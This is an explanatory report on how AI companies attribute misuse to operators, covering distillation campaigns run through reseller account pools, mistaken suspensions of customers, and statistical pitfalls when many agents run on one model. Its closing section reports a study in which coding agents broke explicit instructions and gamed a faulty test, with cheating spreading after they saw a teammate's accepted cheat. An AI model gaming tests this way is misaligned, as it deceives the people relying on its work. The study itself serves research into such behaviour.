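Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post describes types of evidence but includes no addresses, payment records or metadata, so an outsider can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic could have good reasons to withhold such records, such as protecting customers' privacy and not teaching the operators what to change. But it was accusing competitors, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins".

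According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. This makes Anthropic's accusation more plausible, but it does not show who controlled any particular Claude account.

In an advisory on 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, named six Chinese companies, including all three that Anthropic had accused. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies described campaigns against GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence as Anthropic's accusations, though the agencies may also have had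 their own intelligence.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the US accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. That description of distillation is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Whether the accusations have a factual or legal basis would be easier to assess if either side published records. eSecurity Planet notes that large business customers can produce some of the same signs as a distillation campaign, so a high volume of requests doesn't prove there is one.

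### One pool of accounts, many customers

Companies that cannot buy access directly often go through resellers. Anthropic wrote in February that one reseller's network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and had mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It did not say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000 it linked to the three companies.

A social media account usually has one user at a time, but an account in a reseller's pool may carry requests from many customers, and each customer's requests may be spread across many accounts. A provider could therefore group all 20,000 accounts correctly and identify only the reseller, not the customers.

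When a reseller spreads its customers' requests across shared accounts, it is hard to cut off one customer without cutting off the others. Suppose a reseller sends 1,000 customers' requests through 20,000 accounts at random, and one customer, an AI lab, is responsible for 5 percent of the requests. Each account handles 100 requests. The chance that an account has carried none of the lab's requests is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. If the provider bans every account that has carried at least one, it will ban about 19,880 of the 20,000 and cut off nearly all service to the other 999 customers.

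How much this matters depends on who those customers are. Some know that they are evading a regional restriction, and the provider's rules are meant to cut them off. Others don't know that they are using Claude. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic banned the network, those customers might notice only that Kimi had become slower or worse. They could not appeal, because they had no account with Anthropic and didn't know it was involved.

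Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. The provider should revoke these keys along with the reseller's fake accounts, but it also needs to warn the companies and give them new keys.

Relayed requests also make prompts a poor guide to who runs an account. Moonshot forwarded requests from someone analyzing surveillance footage of a single target, and Anthropic thinks this person was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defense agency. An investigator relying on these prompts might have blamed the Chinese military or a Russian contractor for accounts that served an AI company. Billing can also mislead. Criminals used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and every request would have appeared to come from the company whose key was stolen.

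Anthropic ran into this problem on a small scale with an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Only one of them had written the application, so it would have been wrong to attribute all of the account's activity to that researcher.

The largest campaign in the September report shows how pools overlap. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Such a move helps investigators because similar requests stopping in one pool and starting in another suggest a single customer. But some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from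 DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so it would be inaccurate to call it Alibaba's pool.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a group of suspicious accounts to an organization before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. This should let it remove more of an operation at once, which is also why Meta prefers to take down whole networks. However, copying continues during the investigation, and a wrong attribution affects more accounts.

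Some of Anthropic's inferences about resellers are open to question. It wrote that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not its own or any other Chinese company's. Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect exchanges with American models for training. That may be right, but a reseller in China would have a simpler reason to leave out Chinese models, since its customers can get them without help.

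### How OpenAI words its doubts

OpenAI's threat reports deal mostly with propaganda and fraud, and they often give a separate confidence level for each claim. In February 2026, OpenAI described an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. It wrote that parts of the activity "very likely" came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other parts "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Facebook's public information about the operation's Pages listed managers in the three "very likely" countries and no others. OpenAI did not explain its choice of words, but this kind of outside evidence would justify the stronger wording.

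The case studies do not translate "likely" or "very likely" into percentages. Anthropic's "high confidence" refers to the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the claim. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic was more certain about MiniMax than OpenAI was about Pakistan.

OpenAI's attributions also vary in how specific they are, from a location to a name. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company judged likely to have originated in China. One group produced posts blaming data centers for high electricity prices. Its users had uploaded internal work reports, and OpenAI concluded that these users were probably a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments. OpenAI did not name the company or the governments.

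The other group attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Its users wrote in terms typical of China's public security system, and one called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated commenters. OpenAI judged that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish the operators' "precise institutional affiliation". One X account had shared images that an earlier Chinese operation also used. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to link the two operations conclusively, which is sensible because anyone can copy a public image.

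OpenAI cannot always identify the country behind a group of accounts. In its June 2025 threat report, it wrote that it could not determine the location or nationality of a group of fraudulent job applicants. Their behavior was "consistent with" North Korean schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies, and some may have been contractors. OpenAI banned the accounts anyway because the fraud broke its rules regardless of who was responsible.

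### When outside evidence confirms a link

Specific, checkable details make the best confirmation. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit a report on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. According to the report, the campaign had launched a particular hashtag. OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, which fitted the report's timing. The user had also referred to a website by the unusual name "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which OpenAI recognized from the logo of a site it had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024.

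OpenAI drew a weaker conclusion when the match was looser. The same user wrote that the campaigners had spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, and OpenAI found an X account from 2023 called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". It noted the close resemblance but declined to attribute the account to a specific operation.

Independent discovery also helps. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of a Chinese network on X. OpenAI reported that the network had kept running there after losing its ChatGPT accounts. In the June case, X suspended accounts in the network independently of OpenAI's assessment. Two companies with different records had therefore objected to the same accounts, although that does not show who ran them.

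Evidence that someone is connected to an operation can be weak evidence of guilt. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives used in Latin America. The center employed local researchers who, OpenAI concluded, "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A provider that banned everyone connected with the center would have treated the researchers as accomplices.

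Distillation is harder for outsiders to check than propaganda because it leaves no public posts to compare with the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, concerns an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which is normally hidden. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users fit a similar pattern on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the activity.

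OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. This limit was reasonable, since the 4,000 users averaged only four matching prompts each. Anthropic had found both Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar technique on Claude, so the technique alone could not identify either company. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and anyone testing for it would have sent prompts like the attackers'.

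Johnson criticized OpenAI for giving no technical evidence or reasoning for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop, which published the article, that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply.

### Sharing clues between companies

An operator can use several companies' services, so each company may hold only part of the evidence. OpenAI began investigating a Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta, and OpenAI's lead on the Burke institute later helped Meta. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as web domains and IP addresses, with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI has shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

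Reports from other companies can also support an attribution. Anthropic's September report covers a Russian espionage group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

Agreement between companies is weaker evidence if one relied on the other's information. Suppose Anthropic sends a rival an IP address, and the rival uses it to find and ban 50 accounts. If Anthropic then cites those bans as confirmation, it counts its own evidence twice. Anthropic's February post does not make clear whether its partners had identified the same actors before hearing from Anthropic. Twitter appears to have made a worse mistake in 2018 by relying on an outdated Reddit list of suspected trolls.

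The choice of indicator affects how many uninvolved people a shared list will flag. A domain that the operator registered for its own use should lead to few of them, while a rented server may pass to another customer next month. When Anthropic published domains and an address from the dating app case, it included only infrastructure that it believed the operator controlled. A company that receives such a list still needs to know when each indicator was in use and what it shows. For instance, an address shared with a reseller is a reason to investigate an account, but it isn't enough to determine which of the reseller's customers was using the account.

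## Whom have AI companies cut off by mistake?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each cut off customers and later restored their access. Restoring an account does not always mean the company made a mistake, since it may have chosen to be lenient. OpenAI and Google admitted errors in two of the cases below, but the only evidence for one of the others is anonymous posts.

The cases involve four kinds of problem. In a wrong identification, the company mistook the customer for something else, such as a bot or a fraudster. In a wrong scope case, the penalty reached people or services unconnected to the offence. In a disputed rule case, the customer did what the company accuses them of but had no clear warning that it was forbidden. In a system fault, a malfunction suspended accounts that nobody meant to suspend.

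| Case in 2026 | Who lost access | Evidence of a mistake | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Antigravity customers who ran OpenClaw | Google restored everyone but kept the rule | Disputed rule, with some claims of wrong identification |
| Anthropic, 10 April | OpenClaw's creator | Restored within hours, no reason published | Probably wrong identification |
| Anthropic, 17 April | Belo, with more than 60 accounts | Restored after about 15 hours, no reason published | Wrong identification or wrong scope |
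| Anthropic, 20 April | An unnamed agricultural technology company | Anonymous posts only | Unknown |
| OpenAI, June | An unpublished number of users | OpenAI's admission | System fault |
| Google, November | One developer | Google's admission | Wrong identification |

### Belo's 15 hours without Claude

On Friday 17 April, Anthropic cut off Claude access for more than 60 employees of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. They lost their conversation histories, the links between Claude and their other software, and their "skills", which are saved instructions for recurring tasks. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted Anthropic's notice on X. According to the text quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected many signals of usage policy violations, and Anthropic's staff had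 reviewed them. The notice did not identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken or the conduct involved. Belo could appeal only through a Google Form.

Anthropic restored access about 15 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Anthropic did so voluntarily or because of the bad publicity. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) attributes the explanation "false positive" to Anthropic, but the phrase matches Molina's post, which began with the word "Apparently". An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, also describes the suspension as a malfunction, but its text is AI-generated, so it adds no independent confirmation.

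The quick restoration is fairly good evidence that Anthropic made a mistake, but it doesn't show which one. A Tom's Hardware reader suggested that an employee might have asked Claude about crimes, perhaps as research for a novel. In that case, Anthropic may have read the signals correctly but should not have closed 60 accounts because of them. If no employee broke a rule, Anthropic misjudged the company itself. Anthropic did not publish the signals or its reason for restoring Belo's access.

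If the notice was accurate, a person checked the finding before Belo lost access and did not catch the mistake. Anthropic wrote that it had "revoked" Belo's access, but the cut-off was reversible, so it was effectively a suspension.

### An agricultural company whose software kept running

Four days later, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting anonymously as alpinisme, described a similar suspension on the forum Hacker News in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. According to the post, everyone at the company woke up on Monday 20 April to an email saying Anthropic had suspended their Claude account. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so the employee first assumed the ban was personal and tried to remember what could have caused it. The employees learned that it covered the whole company only by comparing notes on Slack. Anthropic had not warned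 the administrators either.

The original post put the number of users at about 70, while a Reddit version quoted by the blog Raw Signal put it at about 110. alpinisme (2026) explained within three hours of posting that the first figure was out of date and the company had 110 users.

The cause of the ban is less clear. An online article by Architect's Tech Stack blames a single employee but gives no source. That claim may have started with the original post, which criticizes banning an organization for one person's behavior. But the poster did not know the cause, and wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had set off the ban.

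Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, and fakes circulate. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real* reports that Anthropic disowned one widely shared ban notice. This story's author gave specific, unflattering details, corrected their own number and conceded that Claude was not essential to the business. That makes the story credible as a description of what the employees experienced, but even an honest employee could not know whether the ban was justified.

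The company also had an API account, which it paid for separately. After Anthropic suspended the employees, the account's access keys still worked, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill. But the same administrators managed both accounts, and because Anthropic had banned their email addresses, they could no longer see the API account's usage or billing. Presumably they could not revoke a key either. Any agents running on those keys could have kept working and spending money without their usual supervisors. Anthropic had no reason to lock the administrators out of the API account if it thought only the employees' chats were at fault. If it thought the company was dangerous, it had left the company's automated access running.

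Suspending a whole company makes every employee's access depend on everyone else's conduct. Suppose each of 110 employees has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of triggering a ban, rightly or wrongly. An employee's yearly chance of losing access is 0.1 percent if the provider bans only the person who triggered the ban, but 10.4 percent (1 − 0.999¹¹⁰) if it bans the whole company. A reader of the post added that anyone with a grudge could get their employer banned by asking a chatbot forbidden questions.

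A provider can still have a good reason to suspend a whole organization if a fraudster controls its account, because the fraudster can replace a banned user with a new one. That reason is much weaker for an established company with a hundred real employees.

The author's company filled in the appeal form and wrote privately to an Anthropic employee who had commented on Belo's case, but a day and a half after the suspension it had received no answer. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in that half-year, but this figure doesn't show how long those users waited.

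Anthropic's current help page describes a process that would have prevented some of the confusion. Banned users can log in to appeal and, within limits that depend on the violation, export their data. Someone whose own account is in good standing can see which of their organizations Anthropic has put on hold and request a review. But according to the page, replies are taking longer than normal.

According to the same page, Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the entire API account. If the threshold is a number of violations rather than a share of requests, a large customer will reach it sooner than a small one whose users break the rules at the same rate.

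### Google and the OpenClaw customers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to a model from a company such as Google or Anthropic. In early 2026, some subscribers connected it to Google's Gemini model through Antigravity, Google's app for programming with AI agents. They used OAuth, which lets a program act on someone's account with a token instead of a password. OpenClaw could then send its own requests through Antigravity's servers, while the customer paid only the flat subscription fee, $250 a month for the top plan.

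In February Google blocked many of these customers. Varun Mohan, who ran Antigravity, said on X that a huge increase in "malicious usage" had made the service much worse for others, and that Google had to act quickly because its capacity was limited. In the same post, quoted by VentureBeat, he acknowledged that some of the customers had not known they were breaking the terms of service. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that Google selected accounts whose activity was mostly not normal use of Antigravity. In many cases, more than 90 percent of the traffic came from other tools.

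Google identified most of these customers correctly but enforced a rule against them without warning. Many openly said they had used OpenClaw, and Google had a plausible reason to object. A flat fee works when people type requests and take breaks, but an agent can run all night. Calling the customers' usage malicious was still unfair if, as Mohan accepted, some of them did not know about the rule. The label implied bad intent, which Google could not establish by measuring traffic.

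People dispute how clear the rule was before February. According to PiunikaWeb, some complained on forums and Reddit that the terms had not explicitly mentioned OpenClaw. Google later named it in its public FAQ, along with two other coding tools. A customer who reads a general ban on unapproved software may not realize that it covers a tool that logs in through Google's own login page.

VentureBeat noted that Google may have had a commercial motive to hinder OpenClaw, because its rival OpenAI had hired the tool's creator, Peter Steinberger, about a week earlier. This doesn't refute Google's explanation, because an overloaded service would have given it reason to act whoever employed Steinberger, and its ban also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

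Google also gave inconsistent accounts of how much it had cut off. HEAL Security reproduces a post in which Mohan wrote that Google had blocked only Antigravity and that customers' other Google services, including AI services, were unaffected. But in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a customer quoted a reply from Google support saying that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, a separate command-line tool for using Gemini. Other customers reported the same, so Mohan's statement was probably wrong on this point.

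The evidence that people lost their entire Google accounts is weaker. One customer in the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* had lost the coding tools but could still use everything else. DeepakNess's blog post *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (2026) describes someone who lost a whole account after connecting Gmail, but not Antigravity, to OpenClaw. If that is accurate, the cause may have been a security system reacting to a program reading the mail, rather than Google's campaign against unapproved tools.

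Some people may have been misidentified within that campaign. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, another forum thread, a customer reported losing access after using Antigravity for a few hours without OpenClaw or any bot. The customer suspected the cause was a browser extension that displayed the remaining usage allowance. In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, another customer had used a third-party coding tool but said it had never been connected to Google. Only Google could check these claims against its traffic records, and its employees' replies on the forum did not settle them.

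Customers had trouble getting any explanation. Several waited six to 13 days without a reply. Support staff told one customer who appealed that a background account needed for the service was "corrupted or deleted". They then advised clearing the browser's cache, and later asked for proof of age. The customer whose thread mentions Gemini CLI waited three weeks to hear that a "zero tolerance policy" ruled out restoring the account.

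On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It did this automatically, and some customers found out only when they tried to log in. The ban on such tools remained, and Google recommended that people who wanted to use them pay for each use through an API key.

The mass reversal shows that an overturn rate can greatly overstate how many suspensions were mistaken. If Google had suspended 1,000 customers, 990 of whom had broken the rule, restoring them all would count as 1,000 reversals but correct only ten mistakes. Google's bigger failure was not warning customers first, since many of the 990 might have stopped using the tool if asked.

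Anthropic handled the same cost problem differently. From 4 April, it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw and charged them separately for that use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Thousands of subscribers faced costs up to 50 times higher, and Steinberger called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. The new rule did not by itself close customers' accounts.

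### The suspension of OpenClaw's creator

Six days after that change, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's own account over "suspicious" activity. The suspension came in the early hours of 10 April, and he had access again later that morning, after his post about it had spread widely (Speak, 2026, *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*). In February, when Google blocked OpenClaw users, he had contrasted the two companies, writing, "Even Anthropic pings me and is nice about issues" (Business Today, 2026).

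Many commenters suspected that Anthropic had suspended the account to punish an employee of its rival OpenAI. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, and offered to help. AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw’s creator from accessing Claude* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this led to the account's restoration. The engineer didn't say why the account was suspended, so outsiders still don't know what Anthropic found suspicious.

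Steinberger may have resembled the people Anthropic was looking for only because of his work. Someone who builds an agent has to test it, and the tests send a model bursts of automated requests that an ordinary subscriber would not send. Robert Delaware similarly resembled the Russian trolls when he used their hashtag to report their hoax.

Researchers who compare models have a similar problem. They use evaluation harnesses, which send a model many standard questions and score the answers. To the provider, this can look like distillation. Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses* reports that an Anthropic representative blamed a developer's ban on a false positive by an automated classifier, and denied that the company bans people for using these harnesses. This brief digest doesn't quote the representative, so it is weak evidence about that ban.

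### OpenAI's fault in June

In June, OpenAI wrote on its service status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored access, then worked on the subscription and credit problems the suspensions had caused. It did not publish the number of accounts or explain the fault.

This is the clearest admission of error among the cases, but also the least informative. The problems with subscriptions and credits show that reopening an account may not undo all the effects of suspending it, especially when other systems have already responded to the suspension.

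### A developer mistaken for a bot

On 28 November a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his entire account, which he said was a secondary one. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, Google notified Noah that the account seemed to have been created or used alongside several others to break its rules, and that a bot might have made it. Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027 if he did not resolve the matter.

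Google had therefore made the same kind of judgment that Meta makes about an account network, and got it wrong. Having several accounts does not prove a violation on an AI service either. In February, an Anthropic employee quoted by PiunikaWeb (2026) said that customers may have more than one account on Max, an expensive Claude subscription, and that the company was looking for people who resell access.

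Google restored the account within a day. In a statement on 30 November, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had "nothing to do with AI usage" (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). It said that automated systems look for signs of hijacking or abuse, as a bank does, and occasionally flag innocent customers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also attributed the suspension to security signals, not to Noah's use of Antigravity (IANS, 2026, *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity*).

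Noah's version of events is consistent with that statement but makes it less reassuring. He said that he had to verify his identity before he could use Antigravity's models, and that Google disabled his account while he was trying to do so. He later said that the fraud system had reacted to a long period of inactivity followed by the start of a trial. If so, nothing he typed to Gemini caused the suspension, but signing up for an AI product may have helped trigger it. Sudden activity on an old, unused account is a reasonable warning sign because operators of fake accounts produce the same pattern, but it also fits many honest people who are trying a new product.

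Google added that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service, not their whole Google account. But customers in February said they had lost access without a warning, and sometimes lost Gemini CLI as well. Google may have changed its practice since then, but it described this approach as standard, and the February cases show that it has not always followed it.

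The policy also would not have protected Noah, because it limits only the penalty for misusing an AI service. Someone suspected of having a hijacked or fake account can still lose everything in their Google account. Google's more relevant promise was to let more people resolve such suspensions themselves with a code sent by text message. A code can help a real owner prove that nobody has hijacked the account, but it is weaker evidence that the owner doesn't run a network of fake accounts, since people who run them can have phones too.

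Noah also had help that few users get. Millions of people saw his post, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised a developer alarmed by it that Google would fix the problem. Belo and Steinberger also regained access after their posts spread, but the agricultural company's appeals were still unanswered when its employee wrote about them. These cases are too few to prove that publicity made the difference, but the same pattern appears in the Tunisian and Russian troll cases on social media.

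### What stops when the account closes

Most of these errors closely resemble errors on social media. Google's mistake about Noah is like Twitter's mistake about Delaware, and OpenAI's fault is like Discord's. The Tunis restaurant whose four managers all lost their Facebook accounts was in a similar position to the agricultural company, since whatever triggered the penalty affected everyone who worked there.

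Mistaken bans by social platforms and AI companies differ more in their consequences than in the errors behind them. A business that loses its Facebook Page loses its audience, but its employees can still write, program and answer emails. Belo's employees lost tools they used to do their work, along with the instructions and past conversations stored in them. An account with another provider would have replaced the model but not that material.

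Molina advised against relying on a single AI provider, though he acknowledged that a company with two has to train its staff on both and maintain two sets of integrations. The agricultural company used other AI tools, which probably explains why its employee called the suspension disruptive but not critical. A long suspension may do less harm to a company like that than the 15-hour one did to Belo.

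Companies also depend on single suppliers for services other than AI. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a cloud host or a login service could have cut Belo off in much the same way. One commenter on the Hacker News post preferred to get AI models through Amazon's cloud service, reasoning that a company banned by Amazon would have bigger problems anyway. This replaces dependence on a young supplier with dependence on an older one that the commenter trusted more, which makes a mistaken ban less likely but more damaging.

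Google customers face this trade-off in an extreme form, because the same account may hold their email, photos and the means of resetting passwords on other sites. A block on one Google service can also spread to others. During the argument over Noah's account, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising program, and that in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the scheme that pays video makers. People who shared the story often missed that Andersen did not say he had lost his whole Google account. He complained that a problem with one payment had shut down two unrelated sources of income.

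## Why is attribution different when one operator runs many agents on one model?

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, April 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X to spread political messages for clients in several countries. The service gave each persona its own political leaning. It used Claude to write the personas' replies and to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

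Facebook and X would have had to connect more than 100 accounts with different names, languages and opinions to uncover the service from their own records. Anthropic could see the instructions for all of them in traffic from what it describes as a single actor, though it did not say how many Claude accounts that actor had. It banned the actor without naming the clients. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any state.

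The Israel-based network that automated its comments through an AI company's API was similar. Meta found that it ran campaigns aimed at eight countries, using accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organizations or activists. It attacked candidates in France's municipal elections, criticized the governments of Iran and Angola, and used a few bots in New York's mayoral race. Meta had to work out that one operator was behind campaigns with so little in common, while the AI company may have had all the comments in one customer's records.

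A provider has this advantage mainly when the operator automates the work. People who type their requests often use separate accounts. The Chinese operators of the campaign against American data centers did so, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

Even when a provider can see a whole fleet, attribution may be harder than on social media. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of a common operator, and the operator may not have wanted the agents to do what they did.

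### Strangers' agents look alike

Platforms link accounts by looking for behavior that unrelated people would rarely share. Agents on the same model and software behave alike even when they have different operators, so similar behavior is weaker evidence that two agents have the same operator.

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the evidence from a similarity is. An investigator starts with the odds that two accounts share an operator and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the similarity occurs between accounts that share an operator than between unrelated accounts.

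Suppose the odds that two accounts share an operator start at 1 to 1,000, and the accounts then post nearly the same advertisement. Accounts with one operator do this 60 percent of the time, and unrelated people who write their own advertisements do it 0.1 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 600, so the odds rise to 600 to 1,000, a probability of 37.5 percent. Now suppose agents run both accounts, and unrelated agents on the same model write nearly the same advertisement 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 6, so the odds rise to 6 to 1,000, a probability of 0.6 percent.

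More matches of the same kind may not help. An investigator who found six matches and multiplied their ratios of 6 would calculate a probability of about 98 percent, but this calculation is valid only if the matches are independent. They aren't if the shared model explains all six. Evidence that doesn't come from the model is more useful. If the two accounts also shared a payment card, and this was 10,000 times more likely with one operator than with two, the probability would rise from 0.6 percent to about 98 percent.

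These figures are invented, but models do give very similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions 50 times and scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

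Different models' outputs also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two shops could therefore post the same opening words even if they had different owners and used models from different companies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

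The objection concerns human creativity, but it also gives investigators a better baseline. If 20 percent of unrelated pairs score above 0.8, pairs run by one operator can be at most five times as likely to do so, even if every such pair does. At 32 percent, the limit is about three times. An investigator who compared two suspicious accounts with randomly chosen ones would calculate a far higher ratio, which would be misleading if the two accounts belonged to unrelated businesses that had given their agents the same job.

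Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A careful operator can therefore make a fleet's posts less alike, while agents whose owners have nothing to hide still resemble each other.

Unrelated agents may make the same choices too. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model. The agents could not communicate, and each had to decide whether to join an activity that ideally a third of the group would join. When all four prompts contained the same random identification number, the agents were unanimous in 91 percent of groups with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88 percent with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently at the same overall rates, 19 and 22 percent of groups would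 have been unanimous.

The models had in effect used the number to randomize their choice. They usually took part if it was in the lowest third of possible values, so the same number led to the same choice. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity only to 61 and 69 percent.

The task was artificial, and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, was unanimous in only 33 percent of groups. But unrelated customers' agents do receive the same inputs, such as the reference number of a public tender. A system like SynchroTrap, which detects accounts that act on the same target at about the same time, could mistake these agents for one operator's fleet.

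AI has also made an attacker's skill a poor clue to who is responsible. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist with stolen keys, various criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom sustained attacks on many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people, so investigators might reasonably have suspected a government.

### One key can have many users

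A provider needs little of this evidence when a customer openly runs its agents on one account, because the keys and the bill already connect them. But a key identifies only the paying customer, and someone else may be instructing the agents. Suppose a software company sells a booking assistant to 2,000 hotels and sends all their requests through one key. One hotel tells its assistant to post fake reviews of a competitor. If the provider treats all the assistants as one operator's fleet, it will blame 1,999 innocent hotels for the fraud.

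The software company could label each request with the hotel it came from, but the provider would have to trust the labels. A dishonest company could invent 2,000 hotels and spread its own misconduct among them. Resellers cause even more confusion, as with the pool of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described.

### Misconduct that nobody ordered

A fake Facebook account normally posts what its operator wants. If 50 accounts in a network break the same rule in the same week, the obvious explanation is that someone planned it. Agents running on one model can produce the same pattern even when their operator has told them in writing to follow the rule.

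*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

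Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It rarely cheated alone, but often cheated after seeing another agent's cheat in a record the team shared.

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
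| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences show that one accepted cheat can turn a mostly honest team into a mostly dishonest one.

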